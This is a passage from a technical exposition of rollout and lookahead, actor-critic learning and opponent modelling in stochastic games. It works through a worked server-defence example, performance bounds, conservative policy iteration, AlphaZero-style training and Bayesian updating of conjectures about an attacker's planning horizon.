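The bound is conservative. In the server game, the largest gap is initially 27.63, in state C. The bound guarantees that one step of lookahead reduces the largest gap to at most 24.86, but it actually falls to 8.47. With two steps, the bound is 22.38 and the actual gap is zero.

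Whether a longer horizon is worth the computing time depends on the size of the game. *Policy Mirror Descent with Lookahead* (2024) notes that when the player knows the model, dynamic programming computes the lookahead by updating every state once per step, so the time grows only linearly with the horizon. Hammar and colleagues measured exponential growth in a game with hidden states, where the player cannot list all the beliefs and must branch out from the current one.

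### The bound for the network game

Hammar and colleagues give a different factor for their network game. Their Theorem 3 has two parts. The first is the policy improvement theorem for every belief the defender might hold. The second is

$$\|\bar J^{\,\tilde\pi} - J^*\| \;\le\; \frac{2\gamma^{\ell}}{1-\gamma}\, \|\bar J^{\,\pi} - J^*\|,$$

where the bar marks a conjectured cost and $J^*$ is the lowest achievable cost against the opponent's real strategy. With $\gamma = 0.9$ the two factors compare as follows.

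| Lookahead horizon $\ell$ | $\gamma^{\ell}$ | $2\gamma^{\ell}/(1-\gamma)$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 18 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 16.2 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 6.97 |
| 28 | 0.052 | 1.05 |
| 29 | 0.047 | 0.94 |

For horizons below 29, only the first part of the theorem guarantees that the rollout strategy is no further from the optimum than the base strategy. The second part's bound is too loose to ensure this. With one step of lookahead in the server game, it permits a gap of 497, although no strategy in that game can have a cost above 30.

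The factor is large because the proof never uses the fact that $\bar J^{\,\pi}$ is the cost of a real strategy. The same argument would work for an arbitrary guess, and the factor is as large as arbitrary guesses require. A player who evaluates its base strategy exactly can replace this factor with $\gamma^{\ell}$. The proof bounds how much the rollout strategy can lose in one step compared with the best action, then multiplies that bound by $1/(1-\gamma)$ to cover all future steps. The 2 appears because the estimate may be wrong about both the action the player chose and the one it should have chosen. The powers of $\gamma$ come from the value iterations and the discounting of the next state.

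Both parts of the theorem bound the conjectured cost of the rollout strategy. The actual cost enters only through the second part's assumption that the conjecture "predicts the game" $\ell$ steps ahead. The proof in the appendix assumes that the conjectures are correct, and it uses this assumption to treat $J^*$ as the solution of the conjectured Bellman equation, which covers the whole future. The two assumptions agree if the rules and players stay the same and the conjecture predicts correctly from every possible belief, even for one step, because it is then correct throughout. A conjecture that is right only for the next $\ell$ steps from the current belief does not satisfy the proof's assumption. If the conjecture is wrong, the theorem does not bound the actual cost.

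Hammar and colleagues also describe the bound as improving "superlinearly" when the horizon grows or when the conjectured cost moves closer to $J^*$. The claim about the horizon is reasonable, since the factor falls geometrically with $\ell$. The claim about the conjectured cost does not follow from the formula, because halving the gap on the right only halves the bound. Improvement does get faster near the optimum, but for a different reason.

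### Lookahead as a step of Newton's method

Newton's method solves a nonlinear equation by replacing the curve with its tangent at the current guess, solving the resulting linear equation, and starting again from the answer. Bertsekas shows that one-step lookahead does exactly this to the equation for the best response, $J = TJ$. For the server, the two components of $TJ$ are

$$(TJ)(H) = \min\{\,0.72\,J(H) + 0.18\,J(C),\;\; 1 + 0.9\,J(H)\,\},$$

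$$(TJ)(C) = \min\{\,3 + 0.9\,J(C),\;\; 1 + 0.9\,J(H)\,\}.$$

Each expression inside the braces corresponds to one action and is linear in the unknown costs. The graph of each minimum therefore consists of flat pieces, and the tangent at a given guess is the piece that attains the minimum there. Choosing the tangent means choosing the action with the lowest value, and solving the linear equations then gives the cost of the strategy made up of those actions.

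At the base strategy's costs, $(19.29, 30)$, the second piece is lower in both states. The equations become $J(H) = 1 + 0.9J(H)$ and $J(C) = 1 + 0.9J(H)$, whose solution is $(10, 10)$. At $(10, 10)$, the first piece is lower in H and the second in C, and solving the equations for those pieces gives $(1.53, 2.37)$. Value iteration from the same start evaluates $TJ$ in each round without solving any equations, and needs 72 rounds to come within 0.01 of the same costs.

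The player only has to pick the minimising action at each move, without solving the linear equations itself. Its cost under the resulting strategy is the one Newton's method would have computed.

Longer lookahead improves the starting point for the Newton step. Bertsekas points out that only the first of $\ell$ lookahead steps is a Newton step, and the other $\ell - 1$ are ordinary value iterations that prepare for it. This is the theoretical basis for his advice to save computation only on the later steps.

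Newton's method is fast near the solution, where the error left after a step shrinks faster than in proportion to the error before it. Bertsekas uses this to explain why game programs such as TD-Gammon and AlphaZero play much better with lookahead than the players their training produced. He calls the same result for general problems plausible and likely to hold under appropriate conditions, but says several of his conclusions still need rigorous proof. In a finite game with a fixed opponent, once the cost estimates are close enough to the true optimum, the minimising actions are optimal and the error disappears. For the server, "close enough" means within 1.53 in each state.

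$T$ is a minimum of linear functions, so it is concave and its graph never rises above any of its tangents. A Newton step therefore never lands below the best response's cost, and a step that starts from the cost of a real strategy can only move down towards it.

A player who prepares for the worst possible opponent loses this property. Suppose the opponent decides whether the game moves to state $x$ or state $y$. The worst case is $\max\{J(x), J(y)\}$, which is convex. Minimising this over the player's own actions gives a function that is in general neither convex nor concave, so tangents can cross the graph and a step can overshoot. Bertsekas credits Pollatschek and Avi-Itzhak with showing that policy iteration may oscillate in such games. *A New Policy Iteration Algorithm For Reinforcement Learning in Zero-Sum Markov Games* (2023) identifies the line of the proof that fails. Optimising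 can only improve on the current strategy's value when there is one player, but the value can move either way when the step optimises for both sides at once. The paper cites work by Van der Wal in 1978 and Condon in 1990 in which the simple version of the method diverges.

Fixing the opponent's strategy replaces the maximum with an average. If the opponent chooses $x$ with probability 0.3 and $y$ with probability 0.7, the future cost is $0.3J(x) + 0.7J(y)$. This is linear in $J$, so the player's minimum over such terms is concave again. Gundawar, Li and Bertsekas (2024), in *Superior Computer Chess with Model Predictive Control, Reinforcement Learning, and Rollout*, use the same reduction for chess, where a program that can predict every reply faces a one-player problem. They say they cannot establish the improvement property when the prediction is only approximate. The solution is also now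 the best response to one particular opponent, so it may do badly against others.

### When the cost estimates are inexact

Simulation only estimates the action values, so the proof must allow for error. Suppose every estimate is within $\varepsilon$ of the true value. The player may overestimate the cost of the base action by $\varepsilon$ and underestimate the cost of another by $\varepsilon$, so the action it chooses can cost up to $2\varepsilon$ more than the base action. The substitutions in the proof add this error once per step, discounted, so the rollout strategy costs at most $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$ more than the base strategy. With $\gamma = 0.9$, this bound is $20\varepsilon$. If the estimates are accurate enough to rank the actions correctly in every state, the rollout strategy costs no more than the base strategy.

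The allowance treats every state alike, although a mistake in a state matters only if the player reaches that state. Hansson and Wahlberg (2026), in *Occupation-Weighted Performance Bounds for Rollout Policies in Stochastic Shortest Path Problems*, weight the error in each state by how often the player visits it. They study problems without discounting, in which play continues until it reaches a terminal state. They start from an exact identity. On each visit to a state, the chosen action's cost may exceed that of the best action, assuming optimal play afterwards. The expected sum of these excesses over all visits equals the strategy's total cost minus the optimal cost.

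The identity also holds for discounted games if each visit is weighted by the discount for its step. In the server game, waiting in C instead of restoring loses 2.76 per visit. A defender who never restores makes 10 discounted visits to C if it starts there and 6.43 if it starts in H. Multiplying the loss per visit by these counts gives 27.63 and 17.76, which are exactly the gaps between this strategy and the best response.

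The rest of the argument shows that the waste per visit is at most $2\varepsilon_+(s)$, where $\varepsilon_+(s)$ covers the expected error at the states that could come next from $s$. The total loss is then at most the expected sum of $2\varepsilon_+$ over the states the player visits. Even large errors in the estimate add nothing to the loss if they occur at states that are never within one move of the player's path. If the player finds only an approximate minimum, the shortfall at each visited state is also added to the sum.

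Hansson and Wahlberg also prove that the factor two is sharp. They construct a chain of states in which the player can always leave at zero cost or move on to the next state at a cost slightly below $2\varepsilon$. Leaving at once is optimal. But the estimates are too high by $\varepsilon$ for the exits and too low by $\varepsilon$ for the states along the chain, so moving on always appears to cost less, and the player incurs a cost of nearly $2\varepsilon$ at every link.

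The server game comes almost as close to the limit. Suppose the base strategy is the best response, with true costs of 1.53 in H and 2.37 in C, and the estimate is 1.54 too high in H and 1.54 too low in C. The defender then estimates the cost at 3.07 for a healthy server and 0.83 for a compromised one. In C, it estimates that waiting costs 3.75 and restoring costs 3.76, so it waits. It also waits in H, so it never restores, and its cost from C rises from 2.37 to 30. The discounted bound is $2\gamma\varepsilon/(1-\gamma) = 18 \times 1.54 = 27.7$, and the actual loss is 27.6. The factor of 18 in the theorem by Hammar and colleagues therefore can't be much smaller if the estimates are arbitrary.

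The damage requires errors in opposite directions. Hansson and Wahlberg show that the factor falls from two to one when the estimates are all too high or all too low. In the server game, an error in H alone would have to exceed 3.07, twice as much as before, to have the same effect. The cost of a real base strategy is never below that of the best response, so it can only overestimate the optimum. This alone would cut the factor of 18 to 9, and the policy improvement argument cuts it further to 0.9.

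The large difference between 9 and 0.9 comes from different definitions of error. Hansson and Wahlberg measure the distance from the estimate to the optimal cost. By that standard, even the exact cost of never restoring has an error of 27.63. Their bound suits a player with a learned evaluation function that approximates optimal play. A player who accurately simulates a poor base strategy gets a better guarantee from the comparison with that strategy.

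Their analysis also covers a player who replaces the opponent's random action with a single nominal one. If this changes the expected future cost of any action by at most $\delta$, the possible waste per visit grows by at most $2\delta$. Suppose the defender assumes that the attacker will hold off in the next step, but uses the exact costs of never restoring after that. In H this lowers the estimated cost of waiting by 1.93, to 17.36, which is less than the 18.36 for restoring. The defender therefore waits in H and restores in C. This happens to be the best response, because the error cancels the overreaction of the exact first step. The bound is therefore only a limit on the harm an approximation can do, and some approximations do none.

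Without discounting, an inexact estimate can also prevent the player from ever reaching the goal. Hansson and Wahlberg give a case in which every step costs 1 and the player, two steps from the goal, can advance or stay put. If the estimate is wrong by 0.5 in both states before the goal, the two actions can look equally good, and a player who breaks the tie by staying never arrives. With errors below 0.5, the player is certain to arrive. An error of at most 0.02, for example, raises an optimal expected time of 20 steps to no more than 20.83.

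All these bounds take the size of the error as given, but it is often hard to determine. Hansson and Wahlberg note that simulating the finished strategy does not show how far the estimates were from the optimal cost, which is unknown in a large game. Comparing the finished strategy with the base strategy is easier, because the player can simulate both against the conjectured opponent and compare their costs.

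## How rollout relates to actor-critic learning

Actor-critic methods learn costs from real play instead of simulating them. The critic estimates the expected cost of the current strategy, and the actor chooses actions and changes in response to those estimates. Bhatnagar, Sutton and colleagues (2007) describe these methods in *Natural-Gradient Actor-Critic Algorithms* as online approximations to policy iteration. Rollout is a single step of policy iteration, so the two are closely related. They differ in how much they change the strategy at once and in which opponent their cost estimates reflect.

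### The two updates

The critic is a function $\hat J_w(s)$ with adjustable parameters $w$, such as the weights of a neural network. After each real step, the player compares the estimate for the old state with the cost it has just paid plus the discounted estimate for the new state:

$$\delta_t = c_t + \gamma \hat J_w(s_{t+1}) - \hat J_w(s_t).$$

This quantity is the temporal-difference error. It is positive if the step turned out worse than the estimate, and the critic then raises its estimate for the old state:

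$$w \leftarrow w + \beta\, \delta_t\, \nabla_w \hat J_w(s_t).$$

The actor is a strategy $\pi_\theta$ with parameters $\theta$ of its own. The gradient $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the direction in which a change of $\theta$ makes the action just taken more likely. The actor moves against that direction if the action turned out badly and along it if the action turned out well:

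$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\, \delta_t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t).$$

The numbers $\beta$ and $\eta$ are small step sizes.

Both updates can use the same error $\delta_t$ because it estimates the action's advantage, $A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - J^\pi(s)$. Because $Q^\pi$ and $J^\pi$ are costs, a negative advantage means that the action is better than the strategy's average. If the critic is exact, the average of $\delta_t$ over the possible next states equals $A^\pi(s,a)$.

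A single value of $\delta_t$ can be misleading, and as with simulated runs, only the average over many steps is reliable. Suppose the defender's critic has the exact costs of never restoring, 19.29 for a healthy server (H) and 30 for a compromised one (C). If the defender restores in H, $\delta_t$ is $1 + 0.9 \times 19.29 - 19.29 = -0.93$, which is the true advantage. Waiting in H has a true advantage of zero, but $\delta_t$ is −1.93 if there is no attack, which happens four times out of five, and 7.71 if there is one.

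Averaged over play, the actor's updates follow the policy gradient, which is the gradient of the strategy's total cost:

$$\nabla_\theta J^{\pi}(s_0) = \sum_s d(s) \sum_a \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\, A^{\pi}(s,a),$$

where $d(s)$ is the expected discounted number of visits to $s$. (Practical algorithms often leave the discount out of the visit counts.) Konda and Tsitsiklis, in *On Actor-Critic Algorithms*, analyse a version that minimises the average cost per step. They let the actor learn on a slower time scale, so that the critic can keep up with the changing strategy, and prove that the gradient then comes arbitrarily close to zero again and again. This guarantees a nearly flat spot in the space of parameters, which need not be a best response.

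They also show that the critic can be much simpler than the full table of action values. An actor with ten parameters needs only ten numbers from the critic, one for each component of the gradient. Rollout is more demanding because its estimates must be accurate enough to rank the actions in the current state.

### Rollout in the same terms

In rollout, the critic is the simulation plus any terminal estimate added where the runs stop, and the actor is the minimisation over actions. Li and colleagues use these names for their method and add a forecaster, which supplies the conjecture. At each step, their critic evaluates the previous step's strategy against the conjectured opponent, so the base strategy changes during play.

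The rollout actor has no parameters and may store no results. In that case, the player repeats the whole calculation if the game returns to the same state. With a trained actor, most of the computation happens during training, so the player only has to evaluate a function during the game.

The rollout actor also switches fully to the best action in one step. Suppose a gradient actor has one parameter per state, restores with probability 0.01 in both states, and uses a step size of $\eta = 0.1$. With an exact critic, a visit to C raises its probability of restoring there from 1% to about 1.011% on average, whereas rollout restores on the first visit. The gradient step is so small partly because this actor seldom tries restoring and so seldom learns its value. An actor that never restores would learn nothing about it, so Konda and Tsitsiklis assume that every action has a positive probability.

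The factor $d(s)$ slows learning further in states that the current strategy rarely visits. *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (Kakade and Langford, 2002) gives an example with two states in which early learning in the first makes visits to the second rarer. The share of time spent in the second state falls from 0.2 to as little as $10^{-7}$, and progress almost stops while the strategy is still far from optimal. Rollout avoids this because it always chooses an action for the state the player is in.

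On the other hand, rollout has to compare the actions, and there may be too many to compare. Manandhar and Banerjee (2024), in *Reinforcement actor-critic learning as a rehearsal in MicroRTS*, study a simple war game in which a player commands up to 70 units, each with 18 types of action, which gives about $10^{87}$ combinations per move. A gradient actor can still learn there because it samples actions instead of listing them all.

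### Whose behaviour the critic reflects

A standard critic learns from costs the player has actually incurred, so its estimates reflect the real opponent without anyone having to model that opponent, but they also reflect past behaviour. Suppose a defender restores only in C, and its critic has correctly learned that this strategy costs 1.53 from H against an attack rate of 0.2. The attacker then switches to a rate of 0.5, which raises the true cost to 3.10. With a step size of $\beta = 0.1$ and a separate estimate for each state, the critic takes about 120 steps on average to close half of that gap. Until then, the actor responds to a mixture of the old attacker and the new one.

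A conjectural critic evaluates strategies against the defender's conjecture, so it can update its estimate as soon as the conjecture changes. When the defender changes its conjecture from 0.2 to 0.5, solving the equations again raises the estimate from 1.53 to 3.10. But if the defender keeps the wrong conjecture of 0.2, the estimate stays at 1.53 no matter how many attacks succeed.

Recomputing also requires a model of the game, which a standard critic does not need. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) reports that exact dynamic programming, where feasible, generally matches or beats learning from samples in its simulations. The case for a learned critic is therefore strongest where nobody can solve or simulate the game well enough.

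### Partial steps with an exact critic

The actor does not have to choose between a full greedy step and a tiny one. It can mix the base strategy with the rollout strategy:

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid s) = (1-\alpha)\,\pi(a \mid s) + \alpha\,\tilde\pi(a \mid s), \qquad 0 < \alpha \le 1.$$

With an exact critic and a fixed opponent, every such mixture has a cost no higher than the base strategy's in any state. The average action value under the mixture is $(1-\alpha)J^\pi(s) + \alpha \min_a Q^\pi(s,a)$, which cannot exceed $J^\pi(s)$, so the result follows by the same substitutions that proved the policy improvement theorem. Efroni, Dalal and colleagues (2018) note in *Multiple-Step Greedy Policies in Online and Approximate Reinforcement Learning* that this result had appeared inside several well-known proofs, but as far as they knew, nobody had stated it explicitly.

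In the server game, the base strategy never restores and the rollout strategy always does. The mixtures have these costs against an attack rate of 0.2:

| Share of the rollout strategy, $\alpha$ | Cost from H | Cost from C |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19.29 | 30 |
| 0.01 | 18.53 | 28.87 |
| 0.1 | 13.43 | 21.10 |
| 0.5 | 7.11 | 9.45 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 |

The half step does better than the full step in both states because the full step restores healthy servers every time, and the half step halves that waste. This result is specific to the example, since a half step cannot do better than a full step that reaches the best response.

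Partial steps are no longer guaranteed to improve the strategy when the lookahead is longer than one action. Efroni and colleagues illustrate this with a tightrope walker whose base strategy is to hesitate everywhere, and who therefore stays off the rope. Suppose, with invented values, that staying off is worth 0, crossing 1 and falling −2. Looking two moves ahead, the walker finds that the best plan is to step on and walk across, but stepping on is good only if the walker then keeps walking. A walker who follows this plan with probability one half at every step will eventually step on, and will then hesitate and fall half the time, for an average of −0.5. Efroni and colleagues prove that with a fixed lookahead of two or more steps, only the full switch, $\alpha = 1$, is sure to improve the strategy in every problem.

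### When states share parameters

The argument for partial steps assumes that the actor can change its behaviour in one state without changing it in others, but in a neural network the same parameters affect many states. An extreme case is a defender whose actor has a single parameter, the probability $x$ of restoring the server, whether it is healthy or compromised.

Suppose $x = 0.5$ and the server is compromised. Rollout correctly chooses to restore now, which costs 7.40, rather than wait, which costs 11.51. But if the strategy is updated to match this choice by setting $x = 1$, the defender also restores the server every time it is healthy. The cost then rises from 7.11 to 10 in H and from 9.45 to 10 in C. A gradient actor with an exact critic would avoid this mistake if it took small enough steps, because its gradient adds up the effects in both states. For games that start in H, it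 would settle near $x = 0.52$.

Sharing parameters in the critic causes a different problem. *Understanding the Pathologies of Approximate Policy Evaluation when Combined with Greedification* (Young and Sutton, 2020) constructs tiny examples with rewards, so higher values are better. From a starting state, the player goes left through B and D or right through C and E. Going right is worth 2 and going left is worth 0. But the critic has to give B and E the same value, and C and D the same value.

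In the first example, the true values are 0 for B, 1 for D, 2 for C and 3 for E. A player who goes left learns the correct values of B and D. The critic then assigns 1 to C, so going right looks better. After going right, the player learns the correct values of C and E. The critic then assigns 3 to B, so going left looks better, and the player switches back and forth forever.

Changing the value of D to −1 makes the outcome worse. After going left, the player compares 0 for B with −1 for C. After going right, it compares 3 for B with 2 for C. It chooses left both times and keeps the worse strategy, even though the critic has no error in any state this strategy visits. The greedy step depends on the value of the path not taken, and the data contain no information about that path.

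Simulation removes this particular fault. A player who simulates both paths to the end gets 0 for B and 2 for C, because no parameter connects them. *A Fast and Reliable Policy Improvement Algorithm* (2016) takes this approach, obtaining estimates by rollouts only in the states the player visits and controlling their accuracy through the number of runs. The fault can return if the player cuts the runs short and adds a learned terminal estimate, since the states at the ends of the runs may again share parameters.

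### Limits on the step size

Kakade and Langford proposed conservative policy iteration for candidate strategies that are better in most states but worse in some. Their update is the mixture above, with any candidate $\pi'$ in place of the exact rollout strategy. The question is how large $\alpha$ can safely be.

Let $G$ be the average saving per step if the player uses $\pi'$ for one action in the states that the old strategy visits, with discounted visits as weights. Let $\varepsilon$ be the largest expected advantage of $\pi'$, positive or negative, in any state. Translated into costs, their bound for a given distribution of starting states is

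$$J^{\pi} - J^{\pi_{\text{new}}} \;\ge\; \frac{\alpha}{1-\gamma}\left(G - \frac{2\alpha\gamma\varepsilon}{1-\gamma(1-\alpha)}\right).$$

The first term is the saving if the player kept visiting the same states as before. The second is a penalty for the change in those visits. After $t$ steps, the chance that the player has used the candidate at least once is $1-(1-\alpha)^t$. Once it has, it may be in states where the candidate does badly. Reducing $\alpha$ shrinks this penalty faster than the saving, so any candidate with a positive $G$ yields an improvement if $\alpha$ is small enough. *Safe Policy Iteration* also argues for small updates on the grounds that the old strategy's action values predict the new strategy's performance well when both lead to similar states.

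In the server game, with always restoring as the candidate and H as the starting state, $G$ is 7.82 and $\varepsilon$ is 11.64. The bound guarantees an improvement only for $\alpha$ below 0.056. Kakade and Langford's recommended step size is about 0.0065, which guarantees a saving of 0.25. That step actually saves 0.50, while a full step saves 9.29. The bound is this loose because it does not account for the candidate being better in both states. Kakade and Langford report that it cannot be tightened in general.

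The full algorithm estimates $G$ by simulation before each update and stops when the saving is too small to distinguish from error. It stops after at most $72R^2/\varepsilon_0^2$ candidates, however many states there are, where $R$ is the largest reward per step and $\varepsilon_0$ is the allowed shortfall of the candidate's average saving from the best possible. This bound assumes that all totals are scaled by $1-\gamma$. The quality of the final strategy depends on where the simulations start. The starting states should cover those that an optimal strategy would visit, which the current strategy may never reach.

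This is awkward to use in practice. *Approximate Policy Iteration Schemes* (2014) points out that the exact result is a random mixture of every candidate so far, so the player must store them all. *Sample-Efficient Model-Free Reinforcement Learning with Off-Policy Critics* (2019), which uses a step of 0.01 in its own experiments, adds that the player would have to recompute the action values before every update. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used actor-critic algorithm, also makes cautious updates, but to a neural network.

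The guarantee may no longer hold after that change. In *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration Beyond the Tabular Case*, Eshwar, Thoppe and colleagues (2025) attribute some of the oscillation and divergence of such algorithms to this gap, and they redesign the critic to close it. In terms of costs, the critic's new estimates must be no higher than its previous ones, and one Bellman update for the current strategy must not raise them. The critic lowers its estimates as far as these two limits allow. The second limit is a version of the condition $TJ \le J$ from the previous section, and it keeps the estimate at or above the strategy's true cost. The true cost may still rise from one strategy to the next, but it cannot exceed the estimate, which never rises.

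The ceiling can be well below the optimum if the critic's functions are too limited. In their tests on inventory control, the method with full greedy steps learned faster than the standard ones and ended with better strategies. On a task with rare rewards, the version with conservative steps was slower but often found a better final strategy. These results are for a single decision-maker. More broadly, Rawat argues that reinforcement learning still has no global convergence guarantees outside problems small enough to store in a table, and that it can settle on a poor strategy without any warning sign.

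### Storing the results of search

AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, combines lookahead with a learned actor and critic. For each position, a single neural network gives a probability for every legal move (the actor) and an estimate of the final result (the critic). Before each move in training, the program searches many continuations. It uses the probabilities to decide which ones to explore, and the estimate instead of playing them to the end. It then picks a move at random, with each move's probability proportional to how often the search explored it.

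After the games, training moves the network's probabilities towards the search's choices and its estimate towards the actual results. The search corresponds to rollout with a truncated horizon, and training stores the search's improvements so that the next search starts from a better base strategy. *Approximate Policy Iteration and Q-Learning* (Bertsekas, 2022) describes AlphaZero as doing such training before play and using the results for further lookahead during play.

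The tightrope example applies to this kind of training. The search looks many moves ahead, but each training step moves the network only part of the way towards the search's result, so the theorem about partial steps does not guarantee that every update is an improvement. AlphaZero still became stronger than the best earlier programs, so the improvements probably outweighed any such failures. For smaller problems, Efroni and colleagues propose a safeguard. Their algorithm learns ordinary action values alongside the values from a longer lookahead. It moves towards the longer lookahead's action if that action's ordinary value is at least as high as the current strategy's, and otherwise towards the best one-step action. They prove that the algorithm converges to an optimal strategy when it stores a separate value for each state and action.

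In AlphaZero, the conjectured opponent plays AlphaZero's own strategy, as in Tesauro and Galperin's backgammon rollouts. The search uses the same network to pick the opponent's replies, from the opponent's point of view. In training, the conjecture is nearly exact because the opponent is the same program.

### Actor-critic methods with a model of the opponent

Most actor-critic methods for games have no separate model of the opponent. In *Actor-Critic Policy Optimization in Partially Observable Multiagent Environments* (2018), Srinivasan, Lanctot and colleagues classify their own algorithms as "forget" because the algorithms adapt mainly to recent experience. Their critics estimate the value of every action, so the actor can compare all actions at once, as rollout does, but each update still changes the policy only slightly.

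Their analysis of games such as poker shows that the critic's estimates still depend on the opponent's strategy. A player who sees only its own cards averages over the hands the opponent might hold, and the probability of each hand depends on how the opponent would have played it. The critic learns this average without representing the opponent's strategy separately. When that strategy changes, the likely hands and future moves both change, and the critic has to relearn its estimates.

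Manandhar and Banerjee add an explicit predictor. In training, their critic receives information from the opponent's side of the battlefield as well as the player's own. The actor receives only what the player would see in a real match, so it can play without the extra information. The predictor is a separate network that learns to relate the player's observations to the opponent's. They use it to direct exploration towards strategies that leave less doubt about the hidden state. In matches against MicroPhantom, a strong program from the game's competitions, this sped up learning compared with a version that had the better-informed critic but no predictor.

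This use of an opponent model tolerates prediction errors fairly well. If the predictor is wrong, the player explores less efficiently, but the critic still trains on real costs. In Li and colleagues' method, the conjecture determines the cost estimates, so an error in the conjecture can change the next action.

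## Forming and revising the conjecture

A player needs a conjecture before its first move and can revise it as the game goes on. The conjecture may be a fixed strategy, a strategy fitted to past play, a probability distribution over several candidate strategies, or a strategy derived by assuming that the opponent also uses rollout.

### Where the conjecture comes from

A fixed conjecture needs no data. Examples are the attack rate of 0.2 in the server game and, in Tesauro and Galperin's backgammon rollouts, an opponent who plays exactly like the base player. But observations cannot correct a fixed conjecture. Hammar and colleagues give the example of NotPetya, malware that spread worldwide in 2017. Security researchers first took it for a version of the ransomware Petya, so many organisations responded as they would to an attacker who wants money. The attackers' real aim was destruction,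 and the mistake delayed effective responses.

A player who has faced the opponent before can estimate its strategy by counting its past actions. A defender who has left a healthy server unprotected ten times and seen three break-ins would estimate the attack rate at 0.3. Small samples give extreme estimates. Southey, Bowling and colleagues (2012), in *Bayes' Bluff*, reduce this problem in poker by starting the counts of folds, calls and raises at two each in every situation. If the opponent then raises three times out of three, the estimated probability of a raise is 5/9 instead of 1.

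Counting works only if situations recur. Southey and colleagues use counting for Leduc hold'em, a research version of poker with six cards. Full Texas hold'em has about $10^{18}$ states, so a player almost never sees the same situation twice. For this game, they use an expert's model with ten parameters, such as how often a player bluffs. These parameters determine the whole strategy, so every hand provides evidence about every situation.

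A single estimate does not show how uncertain it is, so the player can instead assign probabilities to several complete strategies. *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* (Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy, 2015) calls these strategies types. A type can be any program that takes the history of play and returns a probability for each action. An expert can write the types, or a program can generate them from past data. Because each type is a complete strategy, the player can plan for situations it has never met. Albrecht and colleagues find that the starting probabilities can affect long-run payoffs, by an amount that depends on how far ahead the player plans.

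Li and colleagues derive the opponent's strategy by assuming that the opponent also uses rollout. The player then needs to know the opponent's costs, base strategy and lookahead horizon. In their network example, the player knows the costs and base strategy but is uncertain about the horizon, so each candidate strategy corresponds to a whole number.

The horizon matters when an attack takes several steps. Suppose an intruder must first scan a network and then exploit a weakness. The effort of each step lowers the attacker's payoff by 0.5, a break-in is worth 5 from the next step on, and the discount factor is 0.9. The attacker's base strategy is to do nothing. With a horizon of one, the attacker assumes it will do nothing after the scan, so scanning is worth −0.5 and the attacker stays idle. With a horizon of two, the exploit is worth $-0.5 + 0.9 \times 5 = 4$ and the scan is worth $-0.5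 + 0.9 \times 4 = 3.1$, so the attacker scans.

This approach needs very little data, but it depends on knowing what the attacker wants. A defender who mistakes a saboteur for an extortionist may derive the wrong strategy at every horizon.

### Conjectural online learning

Li and colleagues call their method conjectural online learning. For a defender, each step runs as follows:

1. Record the newest observation, such as the number of alerts.
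2. Update the belief about the state by Bayes' rule, using the previous step's conjecture about the attacker.
3. Update the posterior, which is the probability of each candidate horizon given the observations so far.
4. Draw one horizon at random, using the posterior probabilities.
5. Take the attacker's side and compute a rollout with that horizon against the defender's own last strategy. The result is the new conjecture.
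6. Estimate the expected cost of the defender's last strategy against the new conjecture.
7. Improve that strategy by rollout, using the defender's own horizon, and take the resulting action.

The forecaster consists of steps 3 to 5, the critic of step 6 and the actor of step 7.

The conjectured attacker responds to the defender's previous strategy, and the defender then responds to that attacker. This works well if the real attacker reasons the same way. An attacker who anticipates the defender's next improvement may not match any of the candidates, because even candidates with a longer horizon treat the defender's strategy as fixed.

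In the version by Hammar and colleagues, both rollouts start from a fixed base strategy at every step, so improvements do not build up from one step to the next. The defender may also be uncertain about parts of the game itself, such as the probability that an attack succeeds. In that case, it keeps a second posterior for these quantities and draws from it in the same way. The starting probabilities can come from expert knowledge, system measurements or earlier models of the opponent.

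### A Bayesian update with two candidates

Let $\mu_{t-1}(\hat\ell)$ be the probability of horizon $\hat\ell$ before the new observation $o_t$, and let $b_{t-1}$ be the defender's belief about the state. Bayes' rule gives

$$\mu_t(\hat\ell) = \frac{P(o_t \mid \hat\ell, b_{t-1})\,\mu_{t-1}(\hat\ell)}{\sum_{\ell'} P(o_t \mid \ell', b_{t-1})\,\mu_{t-1}(\ell')}.$$

The likelihood $P(o \mid \hat\ell, b)$ is the probability of the observation if the attacker has that horizon:

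$$P(o \mid \hat\ell, b) = \sum_{s'} z(o \mid s') \sum_{s}\sum_{w} b(s)\,\sigma_{\hat\ell}(w \mid b)\, f(s' \mid s,a,w),$$

where $\sigma_{\hat\ell}$ is the attacker's strategy for horizon $\hat\ell$ and $a$ is the defender's last action. The belief update for that candidate already contains this sum, as the number that rescales its results to add up to 1.

Suppose the candidates are horizons of one and two, each with a starting probability of 0.5. With invented numbers, an attacker with a horizon of one breaks into an unprotected server with probability 0.01 per step, which allows for an occasional attack out of character. For a horizon of two the probability is 0.4, which allows for attempts that fail. The server was healthy a moment ago and the defender has waited one step. As in the earlier example, alerts occur with probability 0.8 if the server is compromised and 0.1 if it is healthy.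 The likelihoods of an alert are

$$0.01 \times 0.8 + 0.99 \times 0.1 = 0.107 \quad\text{and}\quad 0.4 \times 0.8 + 0.6 \times 0.1 = 0.38.$$

An alert therefore raises the probability of a horizon of two from 0.5 to $0.38/(0.38+0.107) = 0.78$. If there is no alert, the probability falls to 0.41.

A defender who can see the server learns faster. A break-in raises the probability from 0.5 to 0.98, and two steps without one lower it from 0.5 to 0.27. If the first candidate's rate were 0 instead of 0.01, one visible break-in would rule that candidate out permanently.

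The posterior multiplies the likelihoods of all past observations, which is correct if the opponent keeps the same strategy. Albrecht and colleagues show that it can give wrong beliefs, and they study alternatives for opponents who switch types at random. For example, an attacker might toss a coin before each step to choose between the two rates above. The average rate would be 0.205, and the posterior would become almost certain of the 0.4 attacker, although the attacker uses each type half the time.

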